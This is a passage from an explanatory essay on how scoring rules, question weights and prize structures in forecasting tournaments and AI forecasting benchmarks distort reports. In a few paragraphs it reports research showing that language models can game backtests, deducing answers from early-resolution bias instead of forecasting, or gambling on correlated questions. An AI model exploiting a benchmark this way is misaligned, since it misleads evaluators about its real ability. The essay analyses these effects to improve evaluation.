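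Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a similar rule for the public site that grew out of the project. The site subtracts the crowd's median daily score from the forecaster's average over the days with an active forecast, then multiplies the difference by the share of days the forecaster was active. This is the same as giving the forecaster the crowd's median score on every day without an active forecast.

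Schuler and colleagues object that filling in the crowd's score still lets people benefit from others' work while they wait. Waiting does help their absolute scores, but not their scores relative to the crowd. Someone who knows less than the crowd arguably shouldn't forecast. The 50% rule makes more sense if the organiser wants as many independent early forecasts as possible.

Schuler and colleagues also propose weights that rise steadily over a question's life. They argue that late errors are better evidence of poor judgment because forecasting is easier by then. On a one-year question, the last three months would get 44% of the weight and the first three months 6%. They tested several rules on 414,168 scores from 9,694 forecasters in a four-year tournament, and recommend this one partly because it gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did. Earlier research had found that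 training in probability and working in teams helped forecasters, but under these weights, they may not have improved foresight.

Giving later forecasts more weight is a reasonable way to measure skill if luck affects them less. But people often need a forecast early, while they can still act on it, and a contest with these weights gives entrants little reason to work on early forecasts. Schuler and colleagues reply that accurate early forecasts help managers only if they come from skill, since accuracy that comes from luck won't last.

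### Questions that can resolve yes early

A question such as "Will X happen by December?" can resolve yes on any day, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. Anyone who scores only the questions resolved so far will therefore count too many yeses.

Suppose an organiser has opened 200 such questions at a steady rate over the past two years, each with a one-year deadline. Each event has a 40% chance of happening and, if it happens, is equally likely to do so at any time during the year. The 100 older questions have all resolved, 40 as yes and 60 as no. Of the 100 newer ones, 40 will eventually resolve yes, but on average only 20 have done so by now, and none has resolved no.

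| Questions | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 newer | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 80 |

Half of the resolved questions came out yes, although every event had a 40% chance. A forecaster who honestly said 40% each time looks underconfident and gets a worse Brier score (0.26) than one who said 50% (0.25).

The weights here are outcome-dependent. A question that will resolve yes has a 75% chance of being in the scored set, and one that will resolve no has a 50% chance, so a yes counts 1.5 times as much as a no. The earlier formula gives a best report of 0.4 × 1.5 / (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6) = 50%. A model trained on these questions would learn to forecast the same 50%. If its inputs also included when each question opened, it would learn to forecast 40% for the older questions and 100% for the newer ones.

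*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can exploit this bias in a backtest, where researchers ask it about events that have already resolved as if they were still in the future. The paper's example is a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. The bias favours whichever answer can come early, which here is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. If the question had already resolved in 2025, the answer must therefore be no. A model that can identify the test date as 2025 can deduce this without forecasting.

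Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of those in another were trivial to answer for the same reason. Even 3.8% could matter. If an honest forecast of 40% would score 0.36 on those questions and a model that exploits the bias scores 0, the model's average over the whole dataset improves by 0.014. That is seven times the gap between the trained model and Claude Opus 4.5 in the Polymarket experiment by Afifi and colleagues. The ranking would not change if every model exploited the bias equally, but there is no reason to expect that.

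As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test. In the example, this leaves the 100 older questions, of which exactly 40% resolved yes.

### Averaging over the days a question stayed open

Early resolution can reward dishonest forecasts even if the organiser waits for every deadline. In the tournament that Merkle and Hartman describe, entrants forecast daily whether China and North Korea would have a substantial military conflict in 2014, until one occurred or the year ended. The organisers then averaged the scores over the days the question had been open, a number that depended on the outcome.

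The first day's forecast makes up a tenth of the question's score if the event happens on day 10, but only 1/365 if it never happens. Suppose a forecaster again believes the event has a 40% chance of happening, spread evenly over the year. On average, the first day's forecast gets 6.5 times as much weight if the event happens as if it doesn't, so reporting 81% that day gives the best expected score. If the event hasn't happened by midyear, the honest forecast is 25% and the best report is 32%. Good Judgment Open creates the same incentive because it also closes such questions early and averages over active days. Subtracting the crowd's score doesn't remove this incentive, because the difference between the two scores is weighted in the same way.

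Metaculus avoids this by averaging scores until the scheduled closing date and counting each day after an early resolution as zero. Each day of a one-year question then has a weight of 1/365, no matter when the question resolves. This can disappoint forecasters who were right. Someone who says 80% from the start earns a Baseline score of 68 for each day the question is open, but if the event happens on day 36, the final score is only about 7.

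Honest reporting is also optimal when a question's daily scores are simply summed, but long questions then get more weight. Dividing each sum by the question's scheduled number of days gives all questions equal weight and keeps honest reporting optimal.

Schuler and colleagues propose rising weights, which make the problem much worse if the organiser divides by the total weight of the days a question stayed open. In the same example, the best report on the first day would be 99.6%. Their proof that the score is strictly proper therefore holds only if the number of days is fixed in advance.

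### Why training sets contain mostly short questions

Waiting for every possible answer to be known removes early-resolution bias, but it also keeps recent long questions out of the data. Developers who train language models have even fewer long questions to use, because they want events that happened after the model's knowledge ends. If they collect outcomes one year after that date, a one-week question could have opened on 358 different days, but a six-month question on only 183. If they collect outcomes after six months, hardly any six-month questions would fit.

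Paleka and colleagues point out that this window is shrinking, because new models come out more often and their knowledge ends closer to their release. Some filters raise the share of long questions. For example, researchers often drop questions that attracted few forecasters, which removes many that resolved quickly. But such filters can't add long questions that haven't resolved.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical result. Training the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions with horizons from days to several weeks improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 separate Metaculus questions. These scores average over all horizons, so they don't show how well the model would forecast events a year away.

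The order of training questions can also matter. If a model trains on who won an election before it trains on questions about the primaries, the election result partly reveals the answers. Sorting questions by date prevents this leak, but Paleka and colleagues argue that the model has then always trained on events from just before each question, so it practices forecasting only at short horizons.

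There is little direct evidence on whether skill at short horizons carries over to long ones, and Paleka and colleagues warn that it may not. Records of human forecasts help only a little, because few public forecasts with a horizon of more than about a year have been scored, according to *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*. That analysis used Metaculus and PredictionBook, a site where people record their predictions, and found that forecasters gave events too high a chance of happening, apparently more so at longer horizons. Early resolution can't explain this finding, because it would add extra yes outcomes and make the bias look smaller.

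*Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, which used data from the same two sites, found that forecasts on the same question got better as its resolution approached. But questions with short lives were not clearly easier than questions with long ones on Metaculus, and were not easier at all on PredictionBook. This may be because people ask about different things at different horizons. Few people would ask whether a government will survive until Friday unless it was in trouble. So a model trained on short questions may also be learning from an unusual selection of events.

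### Training on several dates for each event

Developers can get more long-range practice from the events they have by asking for forecasts at several dates. Ye and colleagues did this with AlphaBet. Their training set had 1,028 events with three to ten dates each, giving 3,965 event-date pairs. For comparison, they trained another version on the same events with one date each, divided evenly between early, middle and late dates. Both versions made each forecast without notes from earlier dates.

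Training lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.668 with single dates and to 0.626 with several dates. These scores are again on the 0-to-2 scale and come from the same 230 test events as the experiment with GRPO's division. The table breaks down the difference between the two trained versions by horizon.

| Time until the event closed | Brier gain from several dates |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
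| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Within 3 days | 0.017 |

The gain at the longest horizon is about four times the gain at the shortest. But forecasts made far from resolution usually have larger errors, so they also have more room to improve. On a second benchmark, FutureX, training on several dates improved the overall Brier score by only 0.012.

Training on several dates also gave the model 3.9 times as many distinct situations to learn from. Both runs generated the same number of forecasts per training step, so over the same number of steps, the single-date run repeated each situation about 3.9 times as often. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety in the multi-date run. A run with 3,965 different events and one date each would help to show how much.

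AlphaBet's objective also gives events different weights, because it adds up the scores for all of an event's dates. An event with ten dates counts 3.3 times as much as one with three. If events with more dates also tend to stay open longer, this shifts training towards long-running events. Dividing each reward by the event's scheduled number of dates would remove the extra weight and show whether it mattered.

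Neither version trained only on short forecasts, so the experiment doesn't test whether skill carries over from short horizons to long ones. The median horizon in training was eight days, and "more than 14 days" is far from a year. The results suggest that a developer who already has a set of resolved events should use several dates from each.

### Forecasts of quantities

When forecasters predict quantities, long horizons can get extra weight even if every forecast counts once. Errors in dollars or degrees usually grow with the horizon and, unlike Brier scores, have no upper limit.

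Suppose a price changes by a random amount each week, with the same spread every time. The uncertainty after 52 weeks is √52, or 7.2, times the uncertainty after one week. An honest forecaster's expected CRPS, which extends the Brier score to quantities, is also 7.2 times as large, while the expected squared error is 52 times as large. Cutting the average CRPS by 10% on the one-year forecasts therefore improves the total as much as cutting it by 72% on the same number of one-week forecasts. A forecaster who wants the best total will work mostly on the long horizon, even while reporting honestly on every question.

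In *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, David Bolin and Jonas Wallin showed that the CRPS gives more importance to observations with more uncertainty, which can produce odd rankings when uncertainty varies a lot. The log score doesn't have this problem. If a forecaster states twice the correct spread for a normal distribution, the expected log penalty is 0.32 whether the correct spread is one dollar or a thousand. The expected CRPS penalty is 0.09 times the correct spread, so it is a thousand times as large in the second case. Bolin and Wallin proposed a scaled CRPS that divides the error by a measure of the forecast's own spread. Dividing alone would let forecasters improve their scores by overstating their uncertainty, so the scaled score also includes a penalty for wide forecasts.

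Organisers can also divide each score by a typical error that they estimated beforehand, which is a fixed weight. Dividing by the outcome, as percentage errors do, is a mistake because it makes the weight depend on what happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks next week's cases are equally likely to be 100 or 200. If the organiser divides the CRPS by the outcome, errors count twice as much when the outcome is 100 as when it is 200, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a 67% probability of 100.

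Epidemic forecasts vary especially widely in scale. An error of 10% is 10,000 cases in a country with 100,000 and 100 cases in a country with 1,000, so the larger country dominates an average of absolute errors. In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Nikos Bosse and colleagues recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before computing the CRPS. The score then measures something close to relative error, and it stays proper because the transformation is the same for every outcome.

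Taking logarithms also changes which mistakes count most. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,000 cases before a rise to 2,000, and later predicts 4,000 before a fall to 2,000. The absolute errors are 1,000 and 2,000, so missing the fall counts twice as much. On the log scale, both errors are a factor of two and count equally. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub on the log scale, the rankings of models changed, and missing the start of a wave counted for more. The log scale suits someone who wants early warning of growth, but a hospital planner deciding how many beds to prepare may still care more about absolute errors.

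### Lead times in AI weather models

The same choice arises in training AI weather models. Many of these models predict the weather a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next step. The training loss can cover one step or many, and the number of steps determines how much long-range accuracy counts.

GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts in six-hour steps. Its developers first trained it on single steps, then gradually increased the number to twelve, which covers three days. The training score averaged the squared errors, with equal weight on each step. They found that versions trained on fewer steps were more accurate at short lead times but less accurate at long ones.

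This is partly because squared error rewards a model for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. When a storm could be in any of several places three days from now, the best single forecast under squared error is a blurred storm covering all of them. Training on longer forecasts encourages this blurring, which can reduce accuracy at six hours, when the storm's position is nearly certain. GraphCast uses the same network for every step, so its fit has to be a compromise between short and long forecasts, like that of the straight line fitted to polling leads.

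FuXi, a model from Fudan University also published in 2023, reduces the need to compromise by using three networks, tuned for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15. The later networks still depend on the output of the earlier ones.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trains the ensemble version of its model AIFS, which went into operation in July 2025, on a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead of squared error. The ensemble produces many possible forecasts and can represent uncertainty by putting a storm in different places in different forecasts, so no single forecast has to be blurred. This removes one cause of the conflict between short and long lead times, but the developers still have to decide how many steps to train on and how much weight to give each one.

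## How do tournament rules shape what entrants report?

Entrants in most tournaments choose which questions to answer, so they set some of the weights themselves. This mainly affects where they put their effort. Many tournaments also reward rank instead of score, which can give entrants a reason to report a forecast they don't believe, even if every question has a strictly proper score and a fixed weight.

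### Which questions are worth answering?

Suppose a site ranks forecasters by their average Brier score on the questions they answered. A forecaster who knows the true probability p and reports it expects a score of p(1 − p). If their average so far is B, they should skip any question where p(1 − p) > B. With B = 0.09, they should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*. They also show that if the average is b², any forecast in the narrower range between b and 1 − b makes it worse however the question resolves. For an average of 0.09, that range is 30% to 70%. A forecast of 40% scores at least 0.16. A forecast of 20% could improve the average, but the forecaster should still expect it to make the average worse. Both results use the 0-to-1 Brier score, so users of Good Judgment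 Open, which uses the 0-to-2 scale, would have to halve their scores before applying either formula.

The threshold gets stricter as forecasters follow it. Consider a forecaster who knows that ten events each have a 5% chance and ten others each have a 30% chance. Their expected average score is 0.129 if they answer all twenty questions and 0.0475 if they answer only the first ten. With an average of 0.0475, they should skip every event with a chance between 5% and 95%. The best strategy is therefore to answer only the single safest question, unless the site requires a minimum number of answers.

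Other ways of combining scores favour other questions. A forecaster's gain over the crowd is the crowd's Brier score minus their own. If the crowd's forecast is c and the forecaster knows the true probability is p, reporting p gives an expected gain of (p − c)². The table shows what a forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.09 and an average gain of 0.02 so far should do under four rules.

| Crowd's forecast and true chance | Average Brier score | Average gain over crowd | Total gain over crowd | Total gain over a 50% forecast |
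|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 3% | Answer | Skip | No effect | Answer |
| 50% and 50% | Skip | Skip | No effect | No effect |
| 50% and 70% | Skip | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 5% and 1% | Answer | Skip | Answer | Answer |

The average Brier score discourages forecasters from working on the questions where a forecast would probably be most useful. The average gain over the crowd is better, but it encourages forecasters to ignore the crowd's small errors. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster is certain the event won't happen, the gain is 0.0025, or 0.005 on the 0-to-2 scale. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to gain 0.05 or more per question, so correcting such an error would lower their average.

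When a tournament ranks entrants by total score, any expected gain helps. Good Judgment Open ranks entrants in its challenges by total gain over the crowd's median score, and Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the weighted sum of their Peer scores since March 2024. Both give zero for a skipped question. Correcting a small error still adds little to the total. Correcting a forecast from 5% to 1% gains 0.0016, a twenty-fifth of the gain from correcting one from 50% to 70%. An organiser who cares about a rare disaster can give the question about it a larger weight in advance.

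Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling in the crowd's median forecast for skipped questions and averaging the scores over all questions. This ranks entrants in the same order as their total gain over that median, because the crowd's own score is the same for everyone. Filling in 50% instead rewards entrants for answering more questions, since anyone can beat that forecast when the crowd is nearly certain of the answer.

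Metaculus also awards medals for average Peer score. According to its *Medals FAQ*, Metaculus weights each question in this average by how long the forecaster had a forecast standing, and treats anyone with less than 30 questions' worth of coverage as having 30. Below 30, the average works like a total, so doing very well on one question isn't enough for a medal. Above 30, forecasters again have a reason to skip questions on which they expect to do worse than their average.

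### Copying the crowd and keeping secrets

Total scores can also reward people who know nothing about the questions. If two forecasters say 20% and 80%, their average Brier score is 0.34 whatever happens, while someone who copies their mean of 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better). Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the mean never scores worse than the crowd's average. But copying the median forecast on a yes-or-no question at Good Judgment Open earns about zero, the same as skipping the question.

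On Metaculus, the crowd's forecast has a positive Peer score on average, so forecasters can expect to gain points by copying it. Metaculus hides that forecast at the start of many tournament questions to prevent this. Sempere and Lawsen report an estimate by one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, that a pure copier could reach the top 100 within a few months under the points system that Metaculus used until late 2023. They add that copied forecasts make the crowd slower to react to news if the copiers don't update them.

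Scoring entrants relative to the crowd also discourages them from sharing evidence, because doing so helps their rivals. Half of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus in 2021 commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered. The organisers of one tournament with a $50,000 prize pool began requiring at least three comments from each participant. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying forecasters partly for the crowd's accuracy, but then the organiser can't fix the size of the prize pool in advance.

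They also proved that Good Judgment Open's score was improper because it averaged over only the days before a question resolved. In their example, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance does best by reporting 74% at first. Good Judgment told them that it had raised the problem during the US intelligence tournament its researchers competed in, but that the other participants had voted against fixing it. The site's FAQ, last updated in June 2024, still describes the same score, although the superforecasters' platform uses a proper one.

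### Why prizes reward exaggeration

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question and two forecasters. The first believes the chance of a yes is 80%, and the second believes it is 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the answer is no, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the answer is yes, which they think has an 80% chance.

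Something similar happens with more questions. Suppose an entrant answers 20 independent questions and knows that the likelier answer to each has a 75% chance of being right. The table compares three reports the entrant could submit. "Beating 0.25" is enough to win if every rival reports 50% on every question, while "beating 0.10" might be necessary against hundreds of skilled rivals.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Chance of beating 0.25 | Chance of beating 0.10 |
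|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.202 | 96% | 0% |
| 75% (honest) | 0.188 | 90% | 2% |
| 89% | 0.207 | 79% | 9% |

Reporting honestly gives the best expected score, but not the best chance of winning either contest. An entrant who needs an unusually good score can improve their chances by exaggerating their confidence, which makes the score more variable, while one who is far ahead can protect the lead by understating it.

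In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their own score and beating someone else. They found that such forecasters should typically exaggerate, reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Calibrated forecasters who do this look overconfident, but a reader who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

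Sempere and Lawsen simulated a short contest of ten yes-or-no questions 10,000 times. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and randomly changed it to 0% or 100% were the most likely to finish in the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely to, behind even unskilled forecasters, whose larger errors sometimes helped them.

Real contestants also choose entries to improve their chance of a prize. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, told the site that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that won prizes.

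*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that the incentive to misreport can persist however many questions there are, contrary to what many people have assumed. If a leader knows that the likelier answer to each question has a 90% chance, and uninformed rivals report roughly 50%, the leader is more likely to win by reporting 70% than 90%, provided there are at least 32 questions. As questions are added, the gain in the chance of winning becomes tiny, because such a leader would almost certainly win anyway.

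Monroe and colleagues also prove that two closely matched forecasters will report roughly what they believe if each is uncertain enough about the other's score. They expect this to fail with more than two forecasters, because each then has to beat the best of the others. Among other things, they recommend showing less on the leaderboard, so that entrants don't know whether they are ahead or behind.

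Exaggeration doesn't necessarily make the crowd's forecast worse. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, under one common model of what forecasters know, a simple average is more accurate when forecasters exaggerate than when they report honestly. They reply that other methods of combining forecasts beat simple averaging in practice and can use honest reports. An individual's forecasts are still harder to interpret if nobody knows how much that person exaggerated.

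### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule without randomness can make honesty strictly optimal when there is only one prize. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores earn better odds. Dividing each entrant's score by the total of all scores would reward misreporting, as skill scores can, so they subtract instead, following Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. With n entrants, entrant i wins with probability

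1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − average R of the other entrants)

where R is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. For several questions, the organiser averages these probabilities. In the example with two forecasters, the one who believes 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning with an honest report and 48.5% with a report of 100%.

The drawback of this rule is that the best forecaster rarely wins a large tournament. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance against 99 others. For one question and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other rule that rewards honest reporting is more likely to pick the better forecaster.

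Their alternative for many questions is to hold a separate lottery on each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. Honest reporting is still optimal if entrants regard the questions as independent, and the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as questions are added, though this can take a great many questions. If one of 100 entrants has an average Brier score 0.02 better than the rest, they can expect to win 10.2 of 1,000 lotteries, while each of the others can expect to win about 10. Luck typically changes each count by about 3.

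Metaculus compromises by dividing the prize pool in proportion to the square of each positive total. It calls this "essentially proper" for a large enough number of independent questions. Squaring makes each point worth more to someone with a higher total, so the outcome in which a question goes well counts for more. Suppose an entrant believes 70%, the crowd says 50%, and the rivals' totals are fixed. The entrant's best report is about 74% if they expect 500 points from other questions, and about 72% if they expect 1,000. The distortion is modest for leading entrants in long tournaments, but could be large for someone with few points.

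### Related questions as one large bet

Suppose 40 of a tournament's 100 questions depend on an election that could go either way. Each has a 90% chance of resolving yes if the first candidate wins and a 10% chance if the second wins. An honest forecaster says 50% on all 40 and scores 0.25 on them. Someone who bets on the first candidate and says 90% on all 40 expects to score 0.09 if that candidate wins and 0.73 otherwise. Their expected average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but half the time the bet improves their score for the whole tournament by 0.064, which is probably enough to overtake most honest rivals. Paleka and colleagues warn that AI forecasting benchmarks can reward the same gamble.

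Correlation between questions doesn't change the best report for someone who wants the best expected average, because each question still contributes its own expected score. Correlation matters when the reward depends on rank, since the 40 questions act like one question with 40 times the normal weight. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a single hidden coin toss determines whether every question has a 25% or a 75% chance. With many questions, a forecaster who correctly says 50% will almost always lose to one of two rivals, one who always says 25% and one who always says 75%.

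Lowering the weights of related questions, as Metaculus does, makes this gamble much less attractive. If each election question counts for a fortieth, a correct bet improves the average by only about 0.003. But the organiser has to notice the connection in advance, which is easy for an election and harder for a recession that affects questions on many topics.

Frongillo and colleagues analyse another lottery, in which an entrant's odds rise exponentially with their total score. This lottery keeps reports close to honest if each question is strongly related to only a few others. The researchers also prove that it will probably choose a good forecaster given enough questions. With 100 entrants, the proof requires about 390,000 independent questions to guarantee a 95% chance of choosing one whose average Brier score is within 0.1 of the best. It requires 25 times as many if the questions are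 related in groups of five. The lottery may do better in practice than the proof guarantees.

### Is the Brier Index proper?

The Forecasting Research Institute now uses the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), as the main score on the ForecastBench leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* and wrote that it was strictly proper because a better Brier score always gives a better index. Two readers pointed out that this was wrong, and an addendum dated March 5, 2026 withdrew the claim.

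With only one question, the index is 100 times one minus the absolute error, so the best report is always 0 or 1. With more questions, the square root still rewards variability. Suppose each question independently has a 70% chance of resolving yes. With two questions, reporting 100% on both gives the best expected index. With ten, the best report is about 72%, and with a hundred, about 70.2%.

The addendum makes the same argument and includes a graph showing that, with ten questions, an entrant's best report is already close to their honest one. ForecastBench scores each model on hundreds of questions across many topics and horizons, so the distortion there should be very small, though it would be larger if many of the questions were closely related.

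According to the addendum, the ranking is the same as under the Brier score, so an entrant who cares only about rank has the same incentives. Taking the square root of each question's score before averaging would have been a serious mistake, because the leaderboard would then have ranked models by absolute error.

### Choosing the best of many models

A developer who trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best score may create the same pressure as a prize, even if no version was trained to win. Suppose ten cautious versions each have an expected Brier score of 0.20, and luck typically changes each score by 0.01. Ten bolder versions each have an expected score of 0.21, but luck typically changes theirs by 0.03. If their errors are independent, the best cautious version will score about 0.185 on average and the best bold one about 0.164. The developer will usually release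 a bold version, even though any of the cautious ones would be expected to do better on new questions.

The effect is weaker if all the versions make similar bets, because luck then helps or hurts them together. It also shrinks as the number of independent questions grows.

The evidence that luck affects the top of a leaderboard is stronger than the evidence that selection makes models overconfident. Dominus found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August 2026 had beaten the market prices it was given. Without such a correction, a one-sided test at the usual 5% level would wrongly identify about 25 of 500 forecasters as better than the market if all of them were exactly as good as the market. Training runs also vary by chance, as they did in the experiment with five scoring rules, so choosing the best run partly selects for luck.

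None of this shows that the winning models exaggerate, and it is unclear whether any current model gambles on a shared outcome as Paleka and colleagues describe. To check whether selection favours exaggeration, a developer could choose the best of many versions on one set of questions, then compare its calibration with the other versions' on a later set about unrelated events. If selection does favour exaggeration, the chosen version should be more overconfident than the average version on the later set.

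## How can a leaderboard compare forecasters who answered different questions?

ForecastBench ranks AI systems against superforecasters who answered none of the same questions. The 39 superforecasters forecast only once, in July 2024, and the systems that matched them in 2026 answered questions written much later. A difference in plain Brier scores would partly reflect whose questions were easier, so the ranking requires an estimate of how hard each question was.

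The benchmark releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions, taken from prediction platforms, and half are dataset questions, based on data series. As Karger and colleagues describe, software uses templates to write the dataset questions, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10%. Entrants forecast each dataset question for up to eight dates between a week and ten years ahead. They make only one forecast on each market question, and entrants to the main "tournament" leaderboard see the platform's own forecast from ten days earlier.

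The original design also scored market questions that were still open, by comparing each forecast with the platform's latest forecast. Every question could therefore be used immediately, but the method could reward forecasters for matching the crowd. Someone who believed the probability was 90% and expected the crowd to stay at 60% would have scored best by reporting 60%.

### Estimating difficulty

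For dataset questions, ForecastBench fits a statistical model with one number for each forecaster and one for each question:

score of forecaster f on question i = average + forecaster effect + question effect + error

Suppose A answered only question 1, with a Brier score of 0.08, and B answered only question 2, with 0.25. C answered both, scoring 0.10 on question 1 and 0.30 on question 2. The model ranks B first, even though A's score looks much better, because B beat C by 0.05 and A beat C by only 0.02.

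The comparison depends entirely on C. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 shares no questions with the superforecasters, so the two are linked only through other models that answered questions in both periods. Each link adds some error. The statistical model also assumes that C was equally good both times, but a language model's knowledge goes out of date. If C got worse, the later questions would look harder than they were, and newer systems would look better than they are. ForecastBench limits this problem by leaving out models more than a year past their training cutoff when it estimates difficulty.

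The tournament leaderboard defines a market question's difficulty as the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus gives the figures for the 57 market questions from the superforecasters' round that had resolved by August 2026.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, their 57 questions | 0.083 |
| Market price, the same 57 questions | 0.100 |
| Market price, all resolved market questions | 0.077 |

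Without an adjustment, the superforecasters look slightly worse than the market usually does, even though they beat it by 0.017 on the questions they answered. Chance in which questions were selected can easily produce such a reversal. The market's score has a standard deviation of about 0.15 across questions, so the average difficulty of 57 randomly chosen questions will typically vary by about 0.02, which is more than the superforecasters' lead.

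The Forecasting Research Institute tested several adjustments in simulations where it knew each forecaster's true skill. According to Dominus, the rank correlation with true skill was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, 0.81 for Metaculus' Peer score, 0.78 for a skill score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean the method put everyone in the right order. The size of the difficulty-adjusted score's advantage must depend on how much the simulated question sets differed between forecasters, because the adjustment doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions.

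The adjustment is only approximate, even for market questions. When the market's Brier score is 0.1 worse on one question than on another, the average forecaster's is only about 0.067 worse, so subtracting the full 0.1 favours people who were given questions on which the market scored badly. Part of this comes from sorting questions by outcome, since a surprising outcome worsens the most confident forecaster's score the most. But Dominus found a similar pattern after sorting by price: the average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. Correcting for this would only increase the superforecasters' lead from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

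### Subtract, but don't divide

Neither adjustment gives forecasters a reason to misreport. No one's forecast changes the market's score on the due date enough to matter, so subtracting that score leaves the honest report optimal. In the statistical model, a forecaster's own scores slightly affect the estimated difficulty, but their estimated skill is still a weighted sum of scores, with weights that depend only on who answered which questions.

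Subtracting the market's score also gives no extra credit for information missing from the market price. If everyone answers the same questions, the same amount is subtracted from every forecaster's score, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data.

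Other adjustments are less safe. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) mentions z-scores as a simple way to allow for question difficulty. A z-score is a forecaster's score minus the average score on the question, divided by the spread of the scores. GRPO also divides by the spread, and in both cases the division rewards exaggeration.

### Item response models

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they wanted to compare students who had taken different but overlapping tests. Their solution, item response theory, estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. In a common version, the chance that a student with ability θ answers a question correctly is

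P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Researchers adapt the model to forecasting by replacing right and wrong answers with the probabilities people gave or the scores they earned. ForecastBench's model for dataset questions is a simpler relative that has difficulties but no discriminations.

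Discrimination gives questions different weights. The information a question provides about a student's ability is a²P(1 − P), so doubling the discrimination, a, makes the question four times as informative for a student with an even chance of getting it right. A question the student has a 98% chance of getting right is only about a thirteenth as informative as an equally discriminating one they have a 50% chance of getting right.

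Estimating these extra parameters takes a lot of data. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* models each question's bias, difficulty and discrimination, and found reasonably stable question parameters when people answered the same questions a month later. For that comparison, however, it fixed every discrimination at 1, because estimating discrimination reliably would have taken a larger sample.

Item response models are better suited to studying forecasters than to awarding prizes, because a question's weight can depend on its outcome, which gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. When most skilled forecasters think an event is likely, the model gives the question more weight if the event happens, because they then score better than the rest, and less weight if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80%, and expects the question to count half as much if the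 event doesn't happen, does best by reporting 89%. An organiser could avoid this by setting the weights from earlier questions of the same kind.

### Calibration on mixed topics

An adjusted score still doesn't show whether a forecaster is overconfident or just ignorant. Murphy's decomposition does, but on a mix of topics its uncertainty and resolution terms depend on how the organiser worded the questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten incumbents an 80% chance of re-election, and eight of them win. The Brier score and the uncertainty are both 0.16, and the resolution is zero. Suppose the organiser now rewords five of the questions, exactly one of which the incumbent lost, to ask whether the challenger will win. The forecasts for those questions become 20%. The Brier score is still 0.16, but the uncertainty is now 0.25 and the resolution 0.09, although the forecaster knows no more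 than before.

Merkle and Hartman deal with this by relabelling the answers at random many times and averaging the results of their weighted decomposition. They applied the method to four forecasting systems in the US intelligence tournament, which all made daily forecasts on the same 76 questions. The questions stayed open for 118 days on average. The scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, and "discrimination" here means what Murphy called resolution.

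| System | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.198 | 0.353 |
| 2 | 0.597 | 0.149 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.573 | 0.138 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.553 | 0.136 | 0.349 |

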